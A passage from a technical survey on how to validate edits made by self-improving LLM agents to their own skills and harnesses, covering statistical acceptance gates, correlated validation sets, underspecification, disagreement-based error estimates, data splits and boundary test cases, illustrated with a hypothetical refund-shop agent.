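| SearchQA | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% | 6.0 points |

SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. A version with the paired comparison but no significance test achieved 6.2 points of that gain. Wang and colleagues argue that the benefit grows with the usual gate's regression rate. SpreadsheetBench doesn't fit that pattern, since SAGE's lead there is smaller than on the two benchmarks where few cases broke.

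The lower regression rates are weaker evidence than the scores. The rate is the same fraction that SAGE caps, so a strict cap lowers it automatically. A gate that accepted nothing would have no regressions, and SAGE's rate is zero in at least the 12 settings of the first three rows. The paper gives neither the number of accepted edits nor the values of λ, α and τ, so it doesn't show how much of the fall comes from catching harmful edits and how much from rejecting edits of every kind. The final scores suggest that the rejected edits were harmful on balance, but the comparison leaves out the starting skill. If SkillOpt's edits made that skill worse, a gate that rejected everything would also have scored higher than SkillOpt.

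Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested strict gates over complete runs and got a different result. They wrote down their hypotheses beforehand, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, and measured the real gain on 600 separate questions. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, keeping any rewrite that scored higher on 16 cases gained 13.7 points with the smaller model and 14.0 with the larger. Runs that instead used an exact test at the 5% level, which is SAGE's test with λ = 1, ended 7.4 and 12.3 points lower.

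On 16 cases, that test requires at least five wins even with no regressions, a gain of 31 points. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often brought a real improvement, and the test probably rejected many of these. Later rewrites were mostly harmful, and only 4 to 39% of them were better than the version they would replace. Even with these later rewrites, the usual gate may do less damage than its error rate suggests, because once it accepts a lucky candidate, the next one has to beat that inflated score on the same cases. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, though their experiments did not isolate it.

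They also tried choosing a candidate on one half of the cases and confirming it on the other. This scored 1.6 points lower on average than the usual gate, a difference within the margin of error. A strict gate seems to make most sense once the skill is good. When Hu and Tang restarted from a competent instruction, only 5% of the rewrites on TREC were improvements. If the starting instruction is weak, a strict gate can reject the one edit that matters.

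### Limits, repeats and margins

*SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler safeguard. It accepts a candidate if its wins outnumber its regressions and the regressions are below a fixed share ε of all cases. The refund skill breaks 2 of 40 cases, or 5%, so it passes if ε is above 5%. The limit rejects an edit that fixes many cases but breaks too many others. It needs no extra runs, but it doesn't allow for noise.

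A more serious weakness is that SkillBoost scores candidates on the same cases it drew the failures from. A rule written for one of those cases will usually fix that case without breaking others, so it passes. SkillBoost still did well on held-out tests. With Qwen-3.6-plus on BFCL-v4, a benchmark of tool calls over several turns, it raised the score from 50.7% to 53.0%, while SkillOpt lowered it to 31.3%. But SkillBoost also changes how the optimiser diagnoses failures and writes candidates, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the gate.

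Another option is to require a second win. If a candidate beats the current skill, the optimiser reruns both on the same cases and keeps the candidate only if it wins again. In the selection replay described earlier, unchanged candidates passed a single comparison 24 to 41% of the time, depending on the benchmark. With fresh runs of both versions, the chances multiply, so 6 to 17% would pass twice. Rerunning only the candidate is less effective, because one unlucky score for the current skill helps the candidate in both comparisons. Leaving ties aside, an unchanged candidate then passes one time in three, compared with one in four when both are rerun.

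This rule also rejects some good edits. Suppose an edit reliably solves two more tasks and changes nothing else. If the noise in each comparison is roughly normal, with the spread implied by those acceptance rates, the edit wins both comparisons about 55% of the time on τ³-bench and more than 90% of the time on Terminal-Bench, where results vary less. The second comparison doubles the number of runs, but only for candidates that win the first. It doesn't test the edit on new cases, so an edit that overfits the validation set will probably win again.

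*MedSkill-E2* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) runs each validation task three times and keeps a revised medical skill only if its average score rises. Averaging makes real gains easier to detect but takes three times as many runs. An unchanged candidate can still pass by chance unless the gate requires the score to rise by a minimum margin.

Requiring a small margin of improvement helps only a little. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, a candidate must pass at least three more episodes than the current version, and a candidate with no effect still meets this threshold about 28% of the time. The margin is deliberately permissive because the paper bases its conclusions on held-out tasks. *Self-Harness* (2026) requires a gain on at least one of two sets of cases and no loss on the other. *Masked Erosion* (2026) tested a single-run variant of that rule on repeated runs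 of unchanged agents. The variant accepted 32% of them, compared with 40% for the usual gate and 1.3% for an exact paired test.

A sequential test can save runs by stopping early. *PACE* (2026) introduces one that Hu and Tang describe as a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each regression. It accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 1/α, or 20 for α = 0.05. For one fixed candidate with no advantage, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks the result. The refund skill would finish at 1.5⁷ × 0.5², or about 4.3.

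| Rule | Refund skill (seven wins, two regressions) | Wins needed with no regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average | accepted | 1 |
| SAGE, λ = 1, α = 0.05 | rejected | 5 |
| SAGE, λ = 2, α = 0.05 | rejected | 8 |
| *PACE*, α = 0.05 | rejected | 8 |

### New cases for every decision

All of these rules lose some of their force when an optimiser reuses the validation set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE's test controls the error for one comparison and not for a whole run. Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Skill*, avoid reuse by drawing a fresh batch for every round, usually 120 cases. They compare all the round's candidates with the current skill on that batch. A candidate qualifies if it has more wins than regressions and

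(w − ℓ − 1)/√(w + ℓ) ≥ 1

The refund skill's value is 4/3, so it would qualify, as would a candidate with three wins and no regressions. A candidate with no advantage has about a 16% chance of meeting the threshold, and Ni and colleagues don't correct for trying several candidates or rounds. They rely instead on a final check after the last round, when the optimiser scores every accepted version and the starting skill once on a separate set, usually of 150 cases, and returns the one with the highest score.

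With the same starting skill, the same data and a limit of 7,400 model runs per task, Prompt2Skill scored 48.7% on SearchQA and SkillOpt scored 45.8%. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, they scored 82.5% and 81.3%, but with 1,000 questions that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison is between the two complete methods, so the fresh batches may not be the cause of the differences in score.

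Ten rounds would use 1,200 new cases for acceptance alone. Prompt2Skill collects or generates its cases automatically, but the refund shop would need someone to decide what the policy requires in each case. For spreadsheet tasks, which are expensive to generate, Ni and colleagues request only ten acceptance cases per round. An edit must then gain at least 30 points on the batch to be accepted, so most useful edits would be rejected.

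An acceptance rule needs a margin even when each decision uses fresh cases. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) let a small model rewrite an already strong prompt and drew new cases for each of 100 decisions. With no margin, 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain on the test set, and the average fell by more than two points at some stage in seven of ten runs. With a margin of one standard error, the rule accepted a third as many edits and the average never fell that far. The final gain was almost the same, 3.4 points with the margin and 3.7 without it.

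### Losses that add up

SAGE and SkillBoost compare each candidate with the current version, so small losses can accumulate. Suppose the shop uses SkillBoost's rule with ε at 6%, and four edits in a row each fix three cases and break two others. Every edit passes, and the final skill solves 30 cases, four more than the seed. But it may fail eight of the 26 cases the seed solved.

Hamm and Zhang propose sorting the cases into categories and comparing each category's score with its score at the start of the run, or with its best score so far. In simulations with strongly conflicting edits, they allowed each category to drop by five points. At least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 20 to 58% of runs when the gate compared candidates with the current version, but in fewer than 1% when it compared them with the starting scores.

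They also ran the gates on a prompt for six kinds of task, mostly arithmetic. Without a check on categories, one kind of task fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 13 of 30 runs, while the overall average rose. All 13 had recovered by the final prompt, so a test at the end would have missed the losses. The check against the start prevented these losses in all 15 of its runs. The check against the current version also prevented them, because the runs were too short for small losses to build up. Scores rose 44 points with the usual gate and 37 with the check against the start. Each decision under the second rule took 1,200 prompt runs, with 100 new cases per category for each of the two versions.

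### Testing skills alone and together

In *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents*, Shang and Yang (2026) test a proposed skill by running the agent on the same tasks with and without it. The test has three stages, of six, 12 and 44 tasks. Each stage includes some tasks outside the skill's intended scope, where the skill should do no harm. The first stage allows no regressions on these tasks, and the later stages allow one each. Because each task is run twice, a bad skill can be rejected after 12 runs, while a successful one needs 124. Shang and Yang calculate the exact p-value but do not require it to be low. On household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, the skills raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 40.5% to 47.4%.

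With so few tasks, a skill can appear to help even if the agent never reads it. *Cortex* (2026) put 29 candidates with known answers through its tests. Some candidates that the agent never opened still showed a gain, and for nine of them the gain came from a single run on a single task. Cortex rejects any skill that the agent did not use. This check adds almost no work, but it also rejects good skills that the test tasks give the agent no reason to open.

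A stricter version requires evidence that the skill caused the win. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), a model reads the agent's records and looks for a recovered task that it can trace to the edited component. On 19 recorded decisions, the usual gate would have accepted ten edits, while this one accepted five. One rejected edit had gained 50 points on its batch, but the model could trace no recovery to it. Nobody ran the rejected edits further, so it is unknown whether they were useless.

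Two skills can each be harmless and still conflict. If one skill has the agent refund damaged goods and another has it send a replacement, the customer may receive both. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, therefore use two gates. The first tests each new skill alone on 14 held-out tasks and rejects it if the success rate falls. It also checks the skill's format and has a model look for invented facts and contradictions. The second gate builds a set from the skills that pass, repeatedly adding the one that most improves the set's average over three runs of the 14 tasks and stopping when no skill improves it.

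On command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, an agent that kept every skill improved for three rounds, then lost most of its gain by the fifth. The gated agent improved in every round and ended with about a fifth as many skills. Its final score was ten points above the ungated agent's best, a difference of two or three tasks on the 25-task test set. Deleting the ungated agent's harmful skills afterwards recovered only 17% of the loss, because it had written later skills with the harmful ones in its context.

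Shang and colleagues note that the gates also reject some harmless skills, which holds the agent back in the early rounds. A skill with no effect is as likely to lower the score on 14 tasks as to raise it, so the first gate rejects nearly half of such skills if ties are rare. The second gate takes 42 runs for each set it tests. With 15 surviving skills, trying every remaining skill at each step could require testing 120 sets, or about 5,000 runs.

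### A hidden set that answers sparingly

The reusable holdout keeps one set of cases and limits what the optimiser learns from it. Dwork and colleagues, whose counting argument appeared in the discussion of selection inflation, proposed a procedure called Thresholdout:

1. The program calculates the candidate's average score on the training cases and on the hidden cases.
2. If the two are within a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns only the training average. The optimiser learns very little about the hidden cases.
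3. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden average with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new hidden cases.

Only candidates whose two scores disagree use up the budget, so the set can serve for many candidates that do not overfit.

A gate can do something similar by releasing only "accept" or "reject". With at most k acceptances in T decisions, there are no more than (T + 1)ᵏ possible histories. Hamm and Zhang use this count to bound the error in every measured gain. For n cases treated as one category, with two versions scored per decision and a chance of failure δ, their bound is

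√( 2·[k·ln(T + 1) + ln(4T/δ)] / n )

For the refund shop, with ten candidates, at most two acceptances and δ = 0.05, the bound is 76 points on 40 cases. Reducing it to ten points would take about 2,300 cases. On a validation set of ordinary size, a gate that required gains larger than the bound would reject nearly every useful edit.

Hiding the cases from the editing model is worthwhile even without the guarantee. Hamm and Zhang ran the usual gate on ten reused cases per category. It overstated the final gain by 6.8 points when the editing model could read those cases and by 4.6 points when it could not. The prompts written without access also gained more on the test set, 42.5 points compared with 37.8. However, the developer needs a separate supply of failures for the editing model to learn from, and SkillOpt would have to give up its record of how far each rejected edit lowered the validation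 score.

### Edits that change no measured result

None of these gates would detect the gift-card fault. Suppose a later version of the refund skill still pays out immediately on every order under $50, but has nine wins and no regressions. Its p-value is 0.002 at λ = 1 and 0.03 at λ = 2, so SAGE accepts it. Fresh batches would eventually include some gift-card orders, but the wins could outweigh a few losses on those orders.

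The same gates would block the repair. An edit that adds "check the balance of a gift card before refunding it" improves none of the 40 cases, so every rule that requires an improvement rejects it. Deleting such a check from a skill that already has one would pass any gate that accepts ties. Hamm and Zhang point out that their guarantees, too, cover only the categories that someone has measured.

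## Which cases the validation set contains

A developer who doubts a validation result will usually collect more cases. The calculated standard error shrinks as the set grows, but the standard formulas assume that every case is an independent draw. Developers build many large sets by filling a few templates with different names, products and prices. Cases from one template resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of unrelated cases. However many there are, they don't test kinds of request that the templates leave out.

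### Many cases from few templates

Suppose the refund shop writes 20 templates, such as a cracked item or a lost parcel, and makes 20 cases from each. If the agent fails one cracked-item case, it will probably fail others. Let n be the total number of cases, m the number per template, and ρ the correlation between the results of two cases from the same template. If σ² is the variance of a single result, the variance of the average score is

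σ²/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

because each case contributes its own variance and its covariance with the m − 1 other cases from its template. Independent cases would give σ²/n. The set is therefore only as precise as a smaller set of independent cases, whose size is the *effective sample size*:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 400 cases, 20 per template and a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 400/10.5, or about 38. The shop therefore knows the agent's success rate no more precisely than it did from 40 random requests. Doubling the number of cases per template raises the effective size only to 39, and adding more can never raise it above 40 (the number of templates divided by ρ). Spreading the same 400 cases over 40 templates raises the effective size to 73. Reruns of a single case follow the same formula, with the runs in place of the template's cases, so their benefit also levels off.

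The shop can get a valid margin of error without knowing ρ by averaging the results within each template and treating the 20 averages as 20 observations.

The correlation is sometimes much lower than 0.5. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of a seed prompt and three variants with different names, clause order or layout. For the 12 best models, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20, so the 544 prompts count as 340 to 428 independent ones.

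Close variants were informative here because the models often failed only one of the four. Among families where one of these models gave any wrong answer, 61 to 85% had failures on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three in all six runs. A developer who tests only one wording, even many times, would miss many of these failures.

Kelly and colleagues therefore also report how often a model gets a whole family right, which requires correct answers on all 16 attempts, four at each of the four prompts. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on whole families. Because one wrong answer in 16 fails a family, Claude Opus 5.5's gap behind GPT-6.2 Astra grew from 6.6 points on single tries to 29.4 points on whole families.

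These figures may understate the correlation between ordinary cases, because Kelly and colleagues kept only variants that at least one model in a test panel had failed. The figures also describe models, whereas a comparison between a skill and its seed depends on the correlation between wins and regressions. A rule in a skill often affects every case from a template in the same way. For example, the refund skill fails all gift-card orders, so 20 variants of a gift-card request would expose the fault no better than one.

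### Kinds of case that the set leaves out

Suppose the shop takes its cases from the returns desk for posted goods, which never handles gift cards. The validation set will then contain no gift card cases, however large it is, whereas a random sample of live traffic quickly becomes less likely to miss a rare kind of case as it grows. If 77.5% of 40,000 requests from this desk were solved, the 95% confidence interval would run from 77.1% to 77.9%, but the success rate on live traffic is 73.6%. Adding more cases from the desk narrows the interval around a rate that is too high.

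The possible error in the average success rate depends on how much the mix of cases in the validation set differs from the mix in live traffic. A common measure of this difference is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's two shares. Gift cards make up 0% of the validation cases and 5% of live traffic, and other orders make up 100% and 95%, so the distance is 5%. If the agent does equally well within each category in both places, the two average success rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points, and here they differ by 3.9. A small distance limits the error in the average, but the agent can still fail every case in a category missing from the validation set.

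### Several rules with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the same problem in trained models. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training domain. They found that such models can behave very differently once in use, and they give examples from medical imaging, computer vision and language processing.

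Skills can be underspecified too. All three of these rules would have the same true success rate on the refund shop's validation cases if those cases involve only unused goods sent by post:

| Rule | Faulty charger | Emailed gift card | Half-empty ink cartridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund any order under $50 at once | refund | refund | refund |
| Refund any posted order under $50 at once | refund | hand to a colleague | refund |
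| Refund any order under $50 at once, unless the customer may have used part of its value | refund | check first | check first |

The optimiser would choose among the three rules by chance. They would still score the same after a thousand more requests about chargers, but one gift-card request would distinguish all three.

### Looking for disagreements

A developer can use these ties to find the missing kinds of case, without first knowing the right answers:

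1. Keep every candidate whose validation score is within the noise of the best one.
2. Run these candidates on new inputs, such as last week's live requests, in a copy of the system that cannot pay out any money. Record what each candidate does.
3. Run one candidate twice to find out how often it disagrees with itself.
4. Read the inputs on which different candidates disagree, and look for groups where they do so more often than a candidate does with itself.

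Suppose the shop runs the first and third rules on 1,000 requests, including 50 for gift cards. The two rules give different results on all 50, and on another 60 because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Someone then has to read 110 requests, nearly half of them about gift cards. A random sample of 110 would contain only about five or six gift card requests.

If every request has exactly one right action, then whenever two candidates disagree, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on a share D of inputs, their error rates therefore add up to at least D, and the worse one errs on at least D/2. This bound requires no labels and no assumption about where the inputs come from, but it fails when several actions are acceptable. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for testing many models on the same application, therefore treats a disagreement only as a reason to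 check a case. In its migration project, developers found the first wrong translation that had passed their checks because a cheaper model they tried gave a different result on one unit.

Agreement is much weaker evidence, because different models share training data and tendencies. Candidates from one optimiser share even more, including the seed, the editing model and the training failures. If all ten refund candidates skip the balance check, they will agree on every gift-card order and the method will flag none of those orders.

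### When disagreement equals the error rate

The rate of disagreement estimates the error rate itself if one further condition holds. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in random choices, such as the order of the training data. The share of unlabelled test images on which two classifiers disagreed was close to the share that a single classifier got wrong.

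Their explanation is *calibration*. Imagine training the classifier many times and counting the votes on each input. The votes are calibrated if an answer that gets 80% of them is right 80% of the time. Take requests where 80% of runs refund and 20% refuse:

- Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%.
- If the votes are calibrated, refunding is right in 80% of these requests. A random run is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and wrong in 32%.

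The same calculation works for any split of the votes and any number of answers, so disagreement and error are equal on average.

The true error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement when both classifiers had seen the same training data, and between 0.9 and 1 times the disagreement when they had seen separate data. A team using this method would therefore do better to write its rival skills from separate halves of the training cases.

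The condition is most doubtful on unfamiliar cases, which are the ones that matter here. Jiang and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches after training them on only one of these. For classifiers first trained on a large general image collection, the equality held approximately except in three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and worse again on images from a different source. It also points out that a developer needs labels to check calibration, and could use those labels to measure the error directly. The condition fails completely for gift cards if all ten skills pay out at once, because the action gets 100% of the votes and is never right.

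*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It runs a second model on the first model's answer and calculates how improbable the answer's words are under the second model. This takes a single pass and no labels. On three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. A second model is less likely to help with the refund shop's policy, which it could not have learned from public text.

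### Five ways to split the cases

When a developer divides the available cases into training, validation and test sets, the way of dividing them determines what the test score means:

| Split | Example for the refund shop | Claim that a good test score supports |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Any request can go in any set | The skill works on more requests like the ones collected |
| By template | All lost-parcel requests go in the test set | It works on kinds of request it was not written from |
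| By source | The test requests come from another branch or shop | It works for other customers and products |
| By task family | The skill comes from refunds, the test from exchanges | Its advice is useful for a different job |
| By time | March for training, April for testing | It survives the sort of change that happened in April |

A random split is most misleading when the cases come from templates, because each template then has cases on both sides of the split. A rule about cracked phone cases will be tested on more cracked phone cases. A split by time is closest to how the shop will use the skill, but a test in April doesn't measure how the skill handles the gift-card refunds that come in after Christmas.

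For claims about how a skill does on new sources in general, the effective sample size is the number of new sources tested. A test on 500 tasks from one new source gives a precise score for that source but only one observation of how the skill does on new sources.

### Same benchmark and new benchmark

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tested the same agents under two of these splits. Five methods each revised an agent's harness using 120 legal tasks. The table compares the gains, in points over the original harness, on those 120 tasks, on 40 other tasks from the same benchmark, and on three office-work benchmarks not used in the revision.

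| Method | 120 tasks used | 40 held-out tasks | Three new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| HarnessX | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | 1.7 | 1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | 1.3 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

All five methods looked successful and about equally good on the held-out tasks from the same benchmark, but two of them did worse than the original harness on the new benchmarks. Part of this contrast is due to the small set, because its 40 tasks could not have ranked methods that were so close. RRSI is also the paper's own method. It limits the number of edits per round and rejects edits that mention details of the benchmark.

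In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) split tasks by source as well as by benchmark. They revised a coding agent's harness on 100 tasks from 11 software repositories and tested it on DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 other repositories. The total variation distance between the mix of application areas in the source tasks and in DeepSWE was 0.70, compared with 0.13 for a set taken from DeepSWE itself. Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the source tasks but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE, where RRSI gained only 0.3.

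Their own method gained 3.2 points when it could use all 100 source tasks. With 75 it gained less, and with 25 or 50 it did harm (all figures are percentages of the test runs):

| Source tasks | Wins | Regressions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.1 | 15.3 | −3.2 |
| 50 | 14.7 | 17.1 | −2.4 |
| 75 | 14.2 | 13.0 | +1.2 |
| 100 | 13.0 | 9.7 | +3.2 |

The number of wins hardly changed with the number of source tasks. The improvement came from fewer regressions, as one would expect if the extra tasks had narrowed overly broad advice. TransHarness attaches a trigger to each piece of advice and replays it on recorded attempts at the other source tasks. It drops advice that would trigger in nearly every task, or more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. More source tasks make such faults easier to notice. But there was only one harness of each size, and the 95% confidence interval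 for the 3.2-point gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8. The experiment also increased the number and variety of tasks together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Other results on transfer are mixed. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), Meta-Harness was transferred between two secure-programming benchmarks and scored below the unrevised harness on both, with 39.3% against 42.9% on the first and 36.7% against 46.7% on the second. The percentages would fit sets of 28 and 30 tasks, which would mean losses of one task and three tasks. The paper's own method, which separates general components from benchmark-specific ones and loads only the general ones on a new benchmark, scored 57.1% and 70.0%. Those gains are harder to attribute to chance. *DarwinX* (2026) ran a harness evolved on command-line tasks, unchanged, on 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 84.2% of them, and a reference harness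 solved 80.8%. *DarwinX* suggests that habits such as verifying one's work are useful on both kinds of task.

### What validation chose in 14 settings

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, tested optimised skills on several kinds of new case. They used 14 settings, which were all the combinations of three models and five benchmarks except one that the model could not run. In each setting they ran the optimiser three times from the same starting skill, showing the editing model only failed attempts in one run, only successful attempts in another, and both in the third. Each run lasted up to ten rounds. In each round, the editing model read up to 40 attempts and proposed up to four edits, and the new skill replaced the current one unless its validation score was lower.

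The 42 runs produced 388 candidates, of which 55 set a new best validation score. Most of these (38) came in the first four rounds, although six of the final skills came from rounds six to nine. An evolved skill had the best validation score in 11 of the 14 settings, and the starting skill was kept in the other three. All 11 evolved skills came from runs in which the editing model was shown failures. Successes alone gave it little to correct and sometimes misled it. In one run, an edit based on eight successes called for the full text of an option instead of its letter, and the gate rejected it because validation accuracy fell from 40.0% to 11.4%.

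Liu and colleagues then tested the chosen skills on the benchmark's test set, on three tiers of altered tasks (robustness) and on up to three tiers of new tasks (transfer). The table shows GPT-5.5's score changes, in points, on three benchmarks. OfficeQA contains questions about US Treasury documents, and LiveMath contains multiple-choice questions about recent mathematics papers.

| Tier | What changes | OfficeQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
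|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness 1 | Wording or form of the input | +15.8 | +26.3 | +3.8 and +6.3 |
| Robustness 2 | Irrelevant material added | +10.0 | +39.0 | +12.0 |
| Robustness 3 | Required answer format | +8.2 | +41.3 | +11.0 |
| Transfer 1 | New task, same document | +20.0 | not available | not available |
| Transfer 2 | New source, familiar type of task | +13.1 | +53.3 | 0.0 |
| Transfer 3 | New source, different type or difficulty | +2.1 | +2.9 | −33.3 |

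Of the 11 evolved skills, nine improved the test score, nine improved average robustness and nine improved average transfer. Seven improved both robustness and transfer, and all seven also improved the test score.

The gains fell sharply when the type of task changed, which the averages don't show. On SpreadsheetBench, the second transfer tier contains tasks that change individual cells, and the third contains tasks that change whole sheets. GPT-5.5's skill includes instructions to write calculated values, reopen the saved file and check the target cells, which helped a great deal on cell tasks but barely on sheet tasks. The skills for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro gained 50.3 and 31.0 points on cell tasks, but only 0.6 and 11.1 on sheet tasks. GPT-5.5's starting skill was already better at sheet tasks, so there was less to gain. Still, a developer who validated these skills on a random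 split of cell tasks would have expected far too much from them on sheet tasks.

### A reversal that is mostly noise

GPT-5.5 on LiveMath looks like the clearest failure of validation in the study. The chosen skill raised the validation score by 5.7 points but lowered the test score by 6.6 and average transfer by 16.7. On validation, it solved 20 of 35 problems, only two more than the starting skill. The chosen skill was also the best of 18 candidates across the three runs, so a gain of two problems could easily be due to chance.

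On the test set, the starting skill solved 52 of 106 problems and the evolved skill solved 45. The other two runs had ended with the starting skill unchanged, and when Liu and colleagues tested it again after each, it solved 43 and 46. Its average over the three tests is 47, which reduces the loss from seven problems to two. They also ran each skill three times on a fixed panel of 100 problems, and the evolved skill was ahead every time, by six points on average. The fall in transfer comes from only six problems, four in the second tier and two in the third. Each problem was run three times, so a drop of 33.3 points on the two third-tier problems amounts to two runs out of six.

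The evidence does not show that this skill overfitted, and it may have helped overall. The validation and test results conflicted mainly because the starting skill's first test score was high.

The same check weakens the evidence for one of the nine successes. DeepSeek V4-Pro's skill for LiveMath improved the test score from 10.4% to 20.8%, but the unchanged starting skill scored 23.6% when Liu and colleagues reran it. Some other test gains were under one percentage point, but the large gains on SpreadsheetBench are not in doubt.

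### Several benchmarks in one set

A developer can also include several families of task from the start, so that a rule has to work for all of them. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, had models revise their own harness after batches of 60 tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks covering command-line work, software repair, office documents, banking support and general assistance. There was no validation set, and the framework accepted any revision that ran without errors, so the only safeguard was the model's interpretation of the results from each mixed batch.

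After five rounds, the harnesses of two strong models, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about five points higher on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks. On five new benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 12.5 points on average. Nearly all of that came from one search benchmark, where the original harness had crashed on very long outputs. On the other four, the average gain was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points on the original benchmarks, mainly because its harness deleted earlier messages, including the user's requests, to save space. Variety in the batch did not make up for the missing gate. Xu did not test a single benchmark for comparison, so we cannot attribute the gains to mixing benchmarks.

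In a second stage, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on a new benchmark, and each batch of 40 new tasks also contained 20 old ones it had solved, four from each original benchmark. Its last revision added a rule that made one category of tasks in GAIA2, the assistance benchmark, impossible to complete. The score on GAIA2 fell from 47 to 38, but none of the old tasks in that batch belonged to the affected category. If the category accounts for the whole drop, it made up about a fifth of the GAIA2 tasks the model could solve, and four tasks drawn at random from those would include none from the category 43% of the time.

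This is the gift-card fault in a validation set that a developer would call diverse. An average over the five benchmarks would also have obscured it, because a loss of nine points on one benchmark lowers the average by less than two. Separate scores for each benchmark would help, but with only 12 tasks each, their standard errors are about 14 points, so they can reveal only large failures. Two or three tasks from a category are enough to reveal a rule that breaks every task in it, provided that someone has listed the category and put those tasks in the set.

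## Tests for whether a rule is applied where it should not be

Validation cases usually come from the same records as the failures that prompted the rule, so they include few situations from A ∖ W, where the agent applies the rule outside its scope, W. To find out where the rule fails, a developer has to write cases that resemble those the rule was made for but call for a different action.

### Building boundary cases

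A developer can build a boundary case in three steps:

1. Take a case where the rule holds, and list the facts that make it hold.
2. Change one of those facts and keep everything else the same.
3. Decide the correct action for the changed case, and write it down before running the agent.

Suppose a customer bought a $30 charger by mistake, hasn't opened it and wants a refund. An immediate refund is right because the order cost less than $50 and the unopened charger is still worth what the customer paid. The developer can test the limit stated in the rule by changing the price to $60, or test an unstated limit by replacing the charger with a $30 gift card, in which case the correct action is to check the balance first.

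Changing only one fact makes a failure easy to interpret. If the gift-card customer also wrote in Spanish and threatened to sue, the developer could not tell which change caused the failure. The developer has to decide on the correct answer before reading the agent's reply, because the reply often sounds reasonable and the developer may be tempted to accept it.

The method has a long history in linguistics and in tests of language software. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues applied it to ten existing data sets. Researchers who knew each data set well made small edits to its test examples that usually changed the correct answer. The edited versions of one example form a *contrast set*. In a task on sentence structure, for instance, changing "forks" to "meatballs" in "We ate spaghetti with forks" makes the last phrase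 modify "spaghetti" instead of "ate".

Programs that were among the best of their time scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited examples than on the original test sets. The researchers took the test themselves on four of the data sets and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples, so the edits had not made the examples much harder for people. An edit took one to three minutes for most data sets.

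Gardner and colleagues also measured *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which a program gets every version right, including the original. One program that judged whether a sentence was true of two photographs scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited examples, but its consistency was only 30.1%. Consistency reveals when a program ignores the changed fact, because a program that gives the same answer to both halves of each pair whose correct answers differ can still score 50% but has a consistency of zero.

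### Measuring both kinds of error

Boundary cases and the cases they came from give two error rates:

wrongful-application rate = boundary cases where the agent takes the rule's action / all boundary cases

missed-application rate = in-scope cases where the agent does not take the rule's action / all in-scope cases

A developer needs to measure both the wrongful-application rate and the missed-application rate, because an agent that ignores a skill will probably have a low wrongful-application rate, and an agent that applies it to everything has no missed applications.

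The developer should also run the same cases without the procedure, because the model might make some of these mistakes anyway. The difference in mistakes between the two runs is due to the procedure.

Suppose the refund shop writes 20 pairs, each made up of an ordinary order under $50 and a gift card of the same price. It runs them with the seed prompt, with the refund skill, and with a repaired skill that adds "check the balance of a gift card before refunding it".

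| | Seed | Refund skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary orders refunded at once | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Missed-application rate | 40% | 5% | 15% |
| Gift cards refunded without a check | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Wrongful-application rate | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Pairs with both actions right | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

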